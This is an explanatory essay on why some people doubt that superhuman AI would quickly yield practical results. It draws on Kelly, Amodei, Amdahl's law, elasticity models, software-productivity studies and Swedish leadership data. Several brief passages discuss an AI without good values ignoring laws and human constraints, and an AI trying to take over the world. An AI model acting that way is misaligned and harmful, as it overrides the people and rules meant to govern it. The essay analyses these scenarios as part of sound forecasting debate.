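# Why some people doubt that superhuman AI would deliver practical results

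## What the doubt says and what it does not say

Artificial intelligence (AI) has made some of its fastest progress on tasks that consist mainly of reasoning, such as proving theorems and writing programs. Many people in the field expect systems that outdo the best humans at almost all such work. Some of them also expect large consequences within a few years, such as cures for most diseases, a transformed economy or, in pessimistic forecasts, a machine that takes control of events. Others accept, at least for the sake of argument, that such systems will arrive, but doubt that they would have such large consequences so quickly. They point out that a cure also takes data, experiments, years of waiting and patients who agree to take part, none of which better reasoning supplies by itself.

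People who hold this doubt grant that AI could have superhuman capability but question whether it would lead to practical results. *Superhuman capability* is performance above the best humans on a cognitive task, whatever effect it has in the world. A *practical result* is a change in the world that people wanted, such as a working drug, rather than a good answer or a high test score.

### Doubts of another kind

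An objection to grand hopes for AI is a case of this doubt if it would still hold for a system that made no reasoning errors and inferred everything that follows from what it had read.

The thought experiment assumes that the machine exists, so the claim that nobody can build one is irrelevant, as are complaints about the reliability of today's systems. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it advertised a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a system learns to navigate unfamiliar puzzle environments. That score depended on software scaffolding that rival developers could not use. With the test's neutral scaffolding, the score dropped to 62.7%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The drop is a good reason to ask how capable the model is, but it has no bearing on what a fully capable one could get done.

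Doubt about practical results is harder to separate from doubt about self-improvement, in which AI systems take over AI research and build better systems, which build better ones still, so that capability rises rapidly. Someone can expect this to happen and still doubt that the resulting AI would deliver practical results. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, comes close to this view in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He thinks AI will probably help to build more powerful AI, and that this will matter less than people imagine because things other than intelligence will limit the pace of progress. Someone else might reject runaway self-improvement and still expect moderately superhuman AI to transform medicine. The two questions overlap because AI research needs chips and long training runs as well as ideas. A sceptic can argue that these needs will slow AI research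 too, but that argument is about how capable AI becomes rather than what superhuman AI could achieve.

### Kelly's day after

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, was the first to state the doubt clearly, in *Thinkism* (2008). He criticized the idea of the Singularity, which he took from the writers Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, in which a smarter-than-human AI builds yet smarter ones and these quickly solve all technical problems. Kelly saw nothing in the universe or the human mind that rules out a machine as smart as people, or probably a smarter one, and he thought it could well arrive before 2045. But he argued that if it arrived on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, "not much" would happen the next day.

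He was answering people who had a more detailed timetable, and he quoted a scenario from *Why Work Toward the Singularity*, an essay on the website of the Singularity Institute, which promoted work on smarter-than-human AI. In it, a new AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours. In a few more hours it solves the protein folding problem for artificial proteins, learning to design chains of amino acids that fold into the shapes it wants. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make such chains. Two days later the parcels arrive, someone mixes the contents, and they assemble themselves into a tiny machine, controlled by sound, that can build more advanced machines.

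Almost the only delay in this story is the wait for the courier. Thinking solves every hard step, and it is right the first time. Kelly found the assumption behind this in another line of the same essay, which said that even humans could probably solve the difficulties "given hundreds of years to think about it". He called it thinkism, the belief that thinking smartly enough about a problem is all it takes to solve it.

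Against it he set cases where the missing thing is not a thought. Nobody can work out how the human body functions by reading all the scientific literature, because the literature does not contain enough of the right data. Getting those data takes experiments, and experiments on living things run at the speed of living things. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulation does not get round this in Kelly's view, since someone still has to check the simulated cell against a real one. (Critics reply that a cleverer experimenter needs fewer and shorter experiments.)

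Kelly's argument is a good objection to the Singularity Institute's timetable, but it gives much less support to his opening promise that readers need not worry about the Singularity in their lifetime. He agreed that a super AI would speed up science, hopefully by a lot, and would ask questions no human would ask. He did not estimate how many more experiments biologists would need to cure ageing, or how many of those could run at the same time. Without such estimates, his claim that "not much" would happen the next day is compatible with a great deal happening within ten years.

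### Amodei's two extremes

Amodei took up the ten years. His company sells AI, so he has an interest in high hopes for it, but his essay is also unusually careful about what it assumes. By "powerful AI" he means a system with roughly these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It has every means of acting that a person working remotely has: text, sound, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet.
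- It works on its own for hours, days or weeks at a task and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can run robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its owners can run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at about 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together.

His summary is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the definition word for word in a later essay on the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

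Amodei then rejects two views of what follows. The first is that superior intelligence would build on itself and transform the world within seconds or days. He objects, much as Kelly did, that building hardware and running biological experiments take time however intelligent the builder is. The second is that data or social factors already limit progress so much that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He names the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matthew Yglesias as careful thinkers who have raised this as a serious concern, though he doubts that either fully holds this view. He replies that he can think of hundreds of scientific and social problems on which a large group of very smart people would drastically speed up progress, particularly if they can act as well as analyse.

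Amodei thinks the truth lies somewhere in between and varies by field. He proposes asking about the *marginal returns to intelligence*, or how much a little more intelligence improves results when everything else is held fixed. Economists ask the same question about labour and capital. In Amodei's example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He lists five kinds of things that may similarly limit the gains from intelligence, from the speed of the outside world to the laws of physics. He still expects powerful AI to defeat most diseases within five to ten years of its arrival.

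Amodei and Kelly agree about what superhuman AI would achieve the day after it arrived, but disagree about what it would achieve over the following decade. They disagree partly because they imagine AIs with different abilities. Kelly's "thinkist" AI only thinks, while Amodei's also orders materials, directs laboratory staff and invents measuring instruments. It is easier to show that thinking alone cannot cure cancer than to show that a million tireless research directors cannot. The collider example still applies to Amodei's AI, because physicists can already run experiments and still don't have enough collisions.

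### The common form of the arguments

Most arguments for the doubt share one skeleton:

1. The result needs X.
2. Intelligence does not supply X.
3. X is scarce.
4. So more intelligence adds little to the result.

X can be measurements, years of waiting, or a regulator's approval. In Kelly's example, the result is knowledge of how subatomic particles behave, and X is collision data, which only very large machines produce.

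Each premise has to mean more than its wording suggests. For the third to hold, X must be the *bottleneck*, the input or step that currently limits the result, so that more of anything else adds little, and not merely scarce in the ordinary sense. Amodei gives an example where he thinks people would have misidentified the bottleneck. Biologists have known since the 1980s of the bacterial mechanism behind CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, but took about another 25 years to see that it could edit genes at will. To him this suggests a shortage of ingenuity. A doubter can answer that biologists spent part of those years on the experiments that showed what the mechanism did. This one example does not settle how much of the delay came from a shortage of ingenuity and how much from the time the experiments took.

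The second premise must also rule out the AI supplying X indirectly. An AI cannot produce collision data by thinking, but it might help people build a bigger accelerator sooner. Amodei suggests it might also find ways to learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals, or improve the system of clinical trials. The premise can therefore be true over a week but false over twenty years. The first premise assumes that the result needs a roughly fixed amount of X, which is wrong wherever a better mind could reach the same conclusion from less evidence.

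"Adds little" is vague too, and the people who reach this conclusion mean very different things by it. Some mean a permanent limit. The *ceiling* of a task is the best performance any mind could reach on it, and the *headroom* is the distance from the human level to that ceiling. Where there is almost no headroom, intelligence beyond the human level can never improve performance much. Amodei accepts that such tasks exist, and gives the example of predicting how three bodies move under one another's gravity. He says that in general even an incredibly powerful AI could predict their paths only marginally further ahead than today's computers can.

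A more modest conclusion is that the results will come after a long delay. A cure arrives, but only after the cultures have grown and the trials have run, decades later than the enthusiasts said. Kelly's reasons support this conclusion. An even more modest view is that the gain will be smaller than promised. If AI was supposed to cut a twenty-year project to one year and instead cuts it to eight, the sceptic was right, but the AI was still worth having.

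These conclusions are easy to confuse. A slow clinical trial is evidence of delay, but not of a ceiling. If an AI speeds up a field tenfold, anyone who expected almost no gain was wrong, but anyone who expected a tenfold gain when a hundredfold one was promised was right.

### Mathematics as the contrast case

If superhuman AI would disappoint because practical results require more than intelligence, then it should not disappoint where a result needs little besides thought. Mathematics is the closest example. A mathematician can prove a theorem without growing cell cultures, getting anyone's consent, or waiting for real-world results.

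Progress on research-level mathematics has been very fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. When it launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro later solved 15 of 48, or 31% (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then reached 88% (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI rounded up to 98% in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The model also solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). The two latest scores used a corrected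 set of problems, so they are not exactly comparable with the earlier ones. Faulty problems may have lowered the early scores somewhat, but they cannot account for the rise from 5% to 97.6%.

Test problems have known answers, but on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on open questions, grouped into 372 families of results, all from a model it had not released. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, the company wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The model still has room to improve. It had about 4,000 problems to try, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and OpenAI says it failed on thousands.

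It is still uncertain how many of the manuscripts are correct. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two relied on it. The company also revised fourteen more. Some results come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), dated 29 November, reported that about 42% of the main results had one. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in his area, number theory, and found seven relevant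 and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

People still have to understand a proof after Lean has checked it. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The model needed about 88 hours to find it and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A month later a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported. Mathematicians were still trying to follow the working at the end of October. Even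 in mathematics, the least physical of subjects, the slow step is now reading proofs rather than finding them. How much that matters depends on whether one only wants to know that a theorem is true, which a computer can certify overnight, or also wants people to understand it and build on it, which still takes months of human work.

The dispute is about whether AI will do in other fields what it is doing in mathematics. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who thinks almost nobody is reckoning with the possibility that the models will plough through every discipline this way. The doubters expect otherwise because most disciplines need an X and mathematics hardly does. Both sides would have predicted the models' record in mathematics, so that record cannot settle the dispute.

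A proof is also not yet a practical result. *AI is changing math* (Axios, 2026) suggested that better mathematics could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering, but the doubt is about whether it will. The prospects differ from proof to proof, as OpenAI's claims of 26 October show. One is a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slow any algorithm for certain problems must be. Inc. Russia reported that three specialists are coordinating the checks, including two who proposed the hypothesis in 1999. If the disproof holds, it may lead to faster algorithms in fields such as computational biology, or the new method may be too slow for any real computer. Another is an unpublished 1,147-page proof that Yang-Mills theory, which underpins physicists' account of elementary particles, rests on sound mathematics. The proof would settle part of one of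 the most famous problems in mathematics, but physicists have long assumed that the theory is sound because its predictions already match their measurements.

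## When intelligence is not the scarce input

Biologists and engineers need many inputs besides thought, while mathematicians need few. The sceptic's case depends on how much a shortage of these other inputs limits progress. The marginal returns to intelligence, Amodei's measure of what a little more intelligence adds, can change as intelligence increases. A field may benefit greatly from having a brilliant researcher instead of an average one, but gain little from a further increase in intelligence because something else has run short.

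### Amodei's five limits

Amodei names five things that might run short, and presents the list as a guess:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells divide, animals age and people answer messages at their own pace. Where each experiment builds on the result of the last, the waits add up, and a project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can shorten.
- The need for data. Like Kelly, Amodei points to particle physics, and he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better with the measurements they have.
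- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems, such as his three moving bodies, are hard for any mind to predict far ahead.
- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments stand in the way of many things that would work technically. Amodei's examples are nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators, whose impact he thinks regulation or misplaced fear has reduced.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, chips become unreliable when designers pack in too many transistors, and erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

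Only the laws of physics set absolute limits, and even those can leave a lot of room for improvement. On the forum LessWrong, readers of Amodei's essay compared the energy use of current chips with the physical minimum for ordinary computation. One estimated that the A100, a widely used Nvidia chip, uses about ten million times the minimum, and thought this figure was a little high but the right order of magnitude. With a gap that large, the physical minimum will not hold anyone back this decade.

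Amodei argues that an AI with good values would accept human constraints even where it could get past them, because it would not want to break laws or harm people. An AI without such values might ignore those constraints. Slow regulators therefore give sceptics a reason to expect cures to come late, but a much weaker reason to feel safe from a hostile AI.

### Amdahl's law

For delays, an old rule from computing gives the cost exactly. Gene Amdahl, who designed mainframe computers at IBM, argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a calculation helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. If thinking takes up a fraction p of a project's time, and AI makes it s times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

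1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes ten years, four of them spent thinking and six spent building, growing and waiting. If thinking becomes ten times faster, the four years shrink to about five months and the project takes 6.4 years, a speed-up of 1.56. Even infinitely fast thinking would only shorten the project to six years, a speed-up of 1.67. For faster thinking alone to make a project ten times faster, thinking would have to account for at least 90% of the time the project originally took.

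The arithmetic of Amdahl's law is undisputed, but it is hard to separate the time a project spends on thinking from the time it spends on everything else. If a team spends two years on an experiment that a better scientist would have seen was pointless, those years are recorded as experimenting, even though better thinking would have saved them. Amdahl's law also treats the time spent on everything else as fixed. Suppose a ten-year project consists of four years of thinking and six years of other work. If AI cut the thinking time to zero, the project would still take six years. If better planning also halved the other work, the project would take three years, about 3.3 times as fast as the original.

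### One number

Amdahl's law describes steps in a queue. Economists use a more general formula in which inputs can replace one another to any chosen degree, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (a·I^r + (1 − a)·K^r)^(1/r)

Y is output, I is intelligence, and K is everything else, such as machines, measurements and permissions. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much intelligence counts relative to the rest. The exponent r sets how easily one input can replace the other, and economists usually convert it into the *elasticity of substitution*, 1/(1 − r). At an elasticity of zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like pilots and single-seat planes. Below 1 they are complements, and the scarce one caps output, while above 1 they are substitutes, and enough of one makes up for a shortage of the other.

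If a is 0.5 and both K and I are 1, output is 1. Suppose intelligence, I, then rises a hundredfold. If the elasticity is 0.5, r is −1 and output is 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5), or about 1.98. If the elasticity is 1, the formula becomes √(I × K), which gives 10. If the elasticity is 2, r is 0.5 and output is (0.5 × 10 + 0.5)², or about 30.

| Elasticity | Output at I = 10 | Output at I = 100 | Output at I = 1,000 | Highest possible output |
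|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no limit |

Two people can agree on exactly what an AI can do and still differ fifteenfold about what it will achieve, because one assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and the other assumes 2. Few of them put it in those terms. But they are disagreeing about this elasticity when one says that a million geniuses would still have to wait for experiments on mice, and the other says that the geniuses would find something better than mice.

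Amdahl's law is the case where the elasticity is 0.5. The two formulas are identical when r is −1 and a, the weight on intelligence, is the share of time spent thinking. At this elasticity, output can never exceed 1/(1 − a), which is 1.67 when a is 0.4, 2 when it is 0.5, and 10 when it is 0.9. A sceptic can therefore be right that output is capped and still have to accept that it could rise tenfold.

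If the sceptics are right about the elasticity, a superhuman AI should spend its effort on getting more K. With an elasticity of 0.5 and intelligence already at 100, a hundredfold increase in intelligence adds about 1% to output, while doubling K nearly doubles output, from 1.98 to 3.92.

### Why growth economists expect a cap

Many growth economists expect the elasticity to be low. Their reasoning draws on Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this theory, one bad component can ruin a product however good the rest are. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones later applied the idea to AI. If the tasks that machines take over and the tasks left to people are complements, even fully automating the machines' tasks raises output by only a finite amount, as summarised in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*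 (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). Charles Jones developed the argument further in 2026.

In farming, for example, machines and fertiliser multiplied what one farmer can grow, but people did not eat many times as much. Food became cheap, farming shrank to a small part of rich economies, and people spent the money they saved on things that had not become cheap, such as care and schooling.

The cap holds only as long as people still have to do some essential task. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that Aghion and his co-authors also derived conditions under which automation makes growth accelerate or even explode. An AI that can run robots and design laboratories leaves fewer such tasks for people than one that only answers questions.

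Some people expect a high elasticity, though none of the arguments below includes a measurement of it. One commenter on Amodei's essay could not see how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get round the bottlenecks he lists, when AI would put many times more intellectual labour into them than civilisation has spent on any topic so far. Another thought that humanlike robots alone would make experiments at least ten times faster than working through people. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern responds to a related argument from computer science, that many problems get harder so steeply that extra computing power helps little. Gwern objects that this ignores the additional resources an AI could draw on, and that a small advantage in intelligence can bring a disproportionate return, just as a slightly better general may win the whole war.

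### Software as a test

Software is a good place to measure this, because AI already writes a lot of code and most stages of the work leave a dated record.

In 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools. That result is now out of date. In May 2026 METR reported a survey in which technical workers estimated their own gain from AI at between 1.4 and 2 times (Cunningham and colleagues). Self-reports deserve some suspicion, however. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* that early code-completion tools had modest or no measurable effects even though developers thought well of them.

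Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, through three generations of AI tools. The first was autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types. The second was agents that edit files while the developer watches, and the third was agents that work on a task alone. The researchers compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, because developers who seemed not to use AI in the week of adoption might have been using it privately. They measured how much output rose at each stage from typing code to releasing it.

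| Stage | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Developers wrote seventeen times as much code but shipped 30% more releases. At each stage somebody has to check, combine and decide, and the number of people doing that did not grow seventeenfold. The pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the work arriving from one stage and the effort put into the next. At that elasticity, shown in the top row of the earlier table, a hundredfold increase in one input raises output by about a quarter.

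Users appear to have gained even less. Since mid-2025, the number of new applications has risen sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, mildly on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge, an older download site. Total use of new applications in their first three months, judged by ratings or downloads, did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share of new applications attracted almost no users. The extra applications may be poor, or people may be slow to discover them, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

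The figure of 0.25 comes from counting releases, which doesn't capture improvements in quality. A team that ships a new version every month will keep doing so however much better each version becomes. The GitHub and app-store data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use. Finally, the model assumes that human effort at later stages stays the same, although developers who save time on typing can spend it on reviewing. These three limitations suggest that the true gain in useful software could be larger than 30%, but their combined effect would have to be very large to bring it near seventeenfold.

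A different method gives a similar gap. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a classifier trained to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied to more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. The paper estimates that AI writes about 29% of Python functions in the United States, and that this has raised quarterly output, measured in online code contributions, by 3.6%.

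### One company's bottleneck

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company set his staff a target to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months by using AI.

The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, so He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound rather than as typical. They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared the change in each developer's output after first using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same.

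The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase came from changes that affected everyone at the company, whether or not they used AI. Excluding those changes, the main estimate is that AI had multiplied pull requests by 1.46 by April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, put the average effect at about 14% and 18%, and neither figure is clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows as people get used to the tools. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect remains uncertain.

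The effect on reviewers is much clearer. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level while the number of human reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company then let AI do much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. People also commented on a smaller share of the pull requests they reviewed. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

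Sceptics can point out that the supply of careful human attention hardly changed, and optimists that a company short of reviewers found a replacement within months. Who is right depends on whether the replacement is as good as human reviewers. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which suggests that quality did not suddenly drop, but reversals do not capture outages, undiscovered faults or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

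### AI research as a test

AI research deserves separate treatment because its product is better AI, so a bottleneck here would also slow self-improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power. In their simplest calibration, three numbers multiplied together must exceed 1. Each is an elasticity in the general sense, the percentage by which one thing grows when another grows by 1%:

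1. How much algorithms improve when research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the estimate is 1.
2. How much effective research effort grows when AI becomes more capable. Almost no direct evidence exists.
3. How much capability grows when algorithms improve. The estimate is 6.5, with capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many tests.

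The unknown second number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart.

As a rough check, the economists looked at the sixteen-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not established any clear gain from AI in engineering work. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated in a company survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over sixteen points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey, would be about 4% a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold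 gain.

This is good evidence against the claim that a self-sustaining acceleration was already under way, but weak evidence about the next few years. The 9% is an average over a period in which the tools improved greatly, and the return per point has probably been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that the tools were still helping.

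Experiments are the most obvious candidate for the scarce input. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs of its products. Thinking can replace computing power if cleverer researchers need fewer experiments, but not if every new idea still needs its own large test. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the paper's co-authors, had earlier tried to estimate this elasticity from changes in relative prices, but their findings were inconclusive, so even for AI research nobody knows whether it is above or below 1.

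Progress may also come in short bursts that run out. Code that already runs at half the hardware's maximum speed can at most become twice as fast, however clever the programmer. If the compute needed to train a model is the sum of what two processes use, perfecting one still leaves the compute used by the other, which is another case of Amdahl's law. And progress could accelerate in work where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, without accelerating as much in the abilities that the wider economy pays for.

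### Working round the scarce input

Amodei replies to the sceptics that limits which are rigid this year can loosen within ten years. He expects other inputs to heavily restrict what intelligence can achieve at first, and expects that intelligence will make it possible to get around more and more of these limits, though never all of them. He suggests that AI might help by providing better instruments and methods, and also by helping to create new jurisdictions where medical trials involve less bureaucracy.

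In the formula, the elasticity is low over a month and higher over a decade. The same is true of ordinary goods such as petrol. When petrol becomes expensive, drivers can at first only drive less, but ten years later many of them own cars that use less of it. K can also grow, because a company whose AI brings in revenue can buy more chips and pay for more data. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a later version of their model.

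Amodei's best case for the reply is biology. He estimates that major discoveries, which come about once a year, drive more than half of the field's progress. They are often new measuring tools or techniques for intervening in cells. He thinks that many more talented and creative researchers could raise the rate tenfold or more. Besides the late discovery of gene editing, he gives several other reasons. A tiny number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests skill rather than luck. Successful projects often began as cheap side projects that few people believed in. And many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so different teams could pursue them at the same time.

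If that is right, intelligence produces the tools whose absence was limiting it. But the same facts have other explanations. A scientist with one famous discovery attracts better students and equipment, which makes a second discovery more likely. People also remember the cheap side projects that succeeded and forget the thousands that failed. The tenfold figure is an experienced biologist's untested judgement.

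One sign that AI is overcoming the limits on what intelligence can achieve would be a narrowing gap between code written and products shipped as AI tools take over later stages of the work. The gap had not narrowed in the data that Demirer and colleagues published in May 2026. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, while all three generations of AI tools together raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%. The gain in commits therefore grew fivefold, while the gain in releases grew only threefold.

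Spending offers another way to test whether intelligence and other inputs are complements or substitutes. As thinking gets cheaper, the share of spending that goes to it, by people and machines together, should fall if they are complements, much as the share spent on food did, and rise if they are substitutes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on the tool Claude Code went from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. That looks like a rising share, but spending on the tool started near zero, and the figures leave out wages, which also pay for thinking. The test will be more informative once companies have finished adopting the tools.

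The most direct evidence would come from laboratories. If teams with much better AI start to reach the same kind of result with a third of the experiments, or in a third of the time, then thinking is replacing the scarce input. If they generate ten times as many hypotheses but still run as many experiments per working result as before, then thinking is not replacing that input.

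## What human experience suggests about being smarter

Nobody has yet seen a superhuman AI run a laboratory or a company, so both sides look for evidence in people. Psychologists have measured differences in human intelligence for over a century. Sceptics argue that the smartest people don't get vastly more done than everyone else. If they did, that would be a reason to expect a great deal from an AI smarter than any of them.

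### The argument from clever people

The argument has three steps:

1. The most intelligent people do not dominate business, politics or science.
2. So practical success depends mostly on other things, such as money, tools, connections and luck.
3. So an AI far more intelligent than any person would achieve less than its intelligence suggests.

Sceptics point first to the people with the highest recorded IQs, few of whom are famous for anything else. Successful scientists and leaders usually score well, but sceptics argue that a good score helps someone enter a field and predicts little about what they achieve there.

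Skeptics use two kinds of example to argue that what matters is opportunity and tools rather than intelligence. A king may leave his throne to the ablest of his ten sons, although his country contains a million people abler than any of them. Bronze Age smiths could not make steel because they lacked hot enough furnaces and the trade to supply them, and a genius among them would have lacked both too.

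These examples prove less than they seem to. IQ tests are least accurate at the extremes, because so few people are available to calibrate them, so the record holders may not be the smartest people alive. The king's sons show that intelligence does not get an outsider chosen, which matters for an AI trying to seize power but much less for one whose owners give it a laboratory. The smith had one lifetime and no library, while the AI that Amodei describes starts with modern tools and everything people have written down.

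### Engineers and chief executives

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman give a more careful version of this argument in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They expect AI to surpass people in many technical and creative fields, including software engineering and parts of scientific discovery, but doubt it would be much better than people at running things.

Barak and Edelman distinguish short-term goals from long-term ones. A short-term goal ends in a product that others can judge, such as a program, a bridge design or a scientific paper. A long-term goal, such as making a company as valuable as possible over ten years, needs a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until it has played out. They argue that extra intelligence helps less as the time horizon lengthens. Many real systems are close to chaotic, so beyond some point the best forecast is a rule of thumb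 that a person can use as well as a machine can.

They then compare two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other with AI in every post. If most of the benefit of AI lies in short-term work, both firms get most of it, and the AI chief executive adds little. By the same reasoning, an AI that tried to take over the world would face people with AI tools of their own, not people as they are today. The human chief executive would not need to be able to devise the AI advisers' plans, because checking a solution is usually easier than finding it. For example, physicists took decades to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates now learn it in a few terms.

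Barak and Edelman's own footnote on chess complicates this conclusion. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. Since AlphaZero appeared and chess software became much stronger, there seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams, presumably because the person would contribute nothing. Barak and Edelman can answer that business, unlike chess, is full of surprises from outside. But then their case depends on how unpredictable business is, which they assume in the thought experiment rather than show.

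The division of jobs is also rough. A reader of the essay objected that mathematicians pursue research programmes for decades, while many companies plan for the next quarter and many politicians for the next election.

### The Swedish conscripts

Barak and Edelman took their evidence from Sweden, where the army used to test almost every young man. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the test results of men born between 1951 and 1980 to their later careers. The men took a written reasoning test at 18 or 19 and received a score from 1 to 9. The middle fifth got a 5 and the top 4% got a 9. A psychologist also interviewed those who scored at least 5 and rated their potential as leaders.

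| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 513 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

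The doctors outscore every group of leaders, but the chief executives of large companies earn three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. (A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are, and about one man in six scores more than one above average.) The chief executives of large companies average only about 0.85 standard deviations above it.

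Other patterns in the same data count against their reading. Chief executives of larger companies have higher average scores. In politics, Dal Bó and colleagues found that the average score rises from unsuccessful candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. If intelligence mattered less in larger and longer-term jobs, scores should fall as jobs get larger and longer-term. The leaders also did better in the psychologists' interviews than the academics, whose leadership ratings were among the lowest. Companies and parties seem to choose people for several qualities, while medical schools choose mainly on grades.

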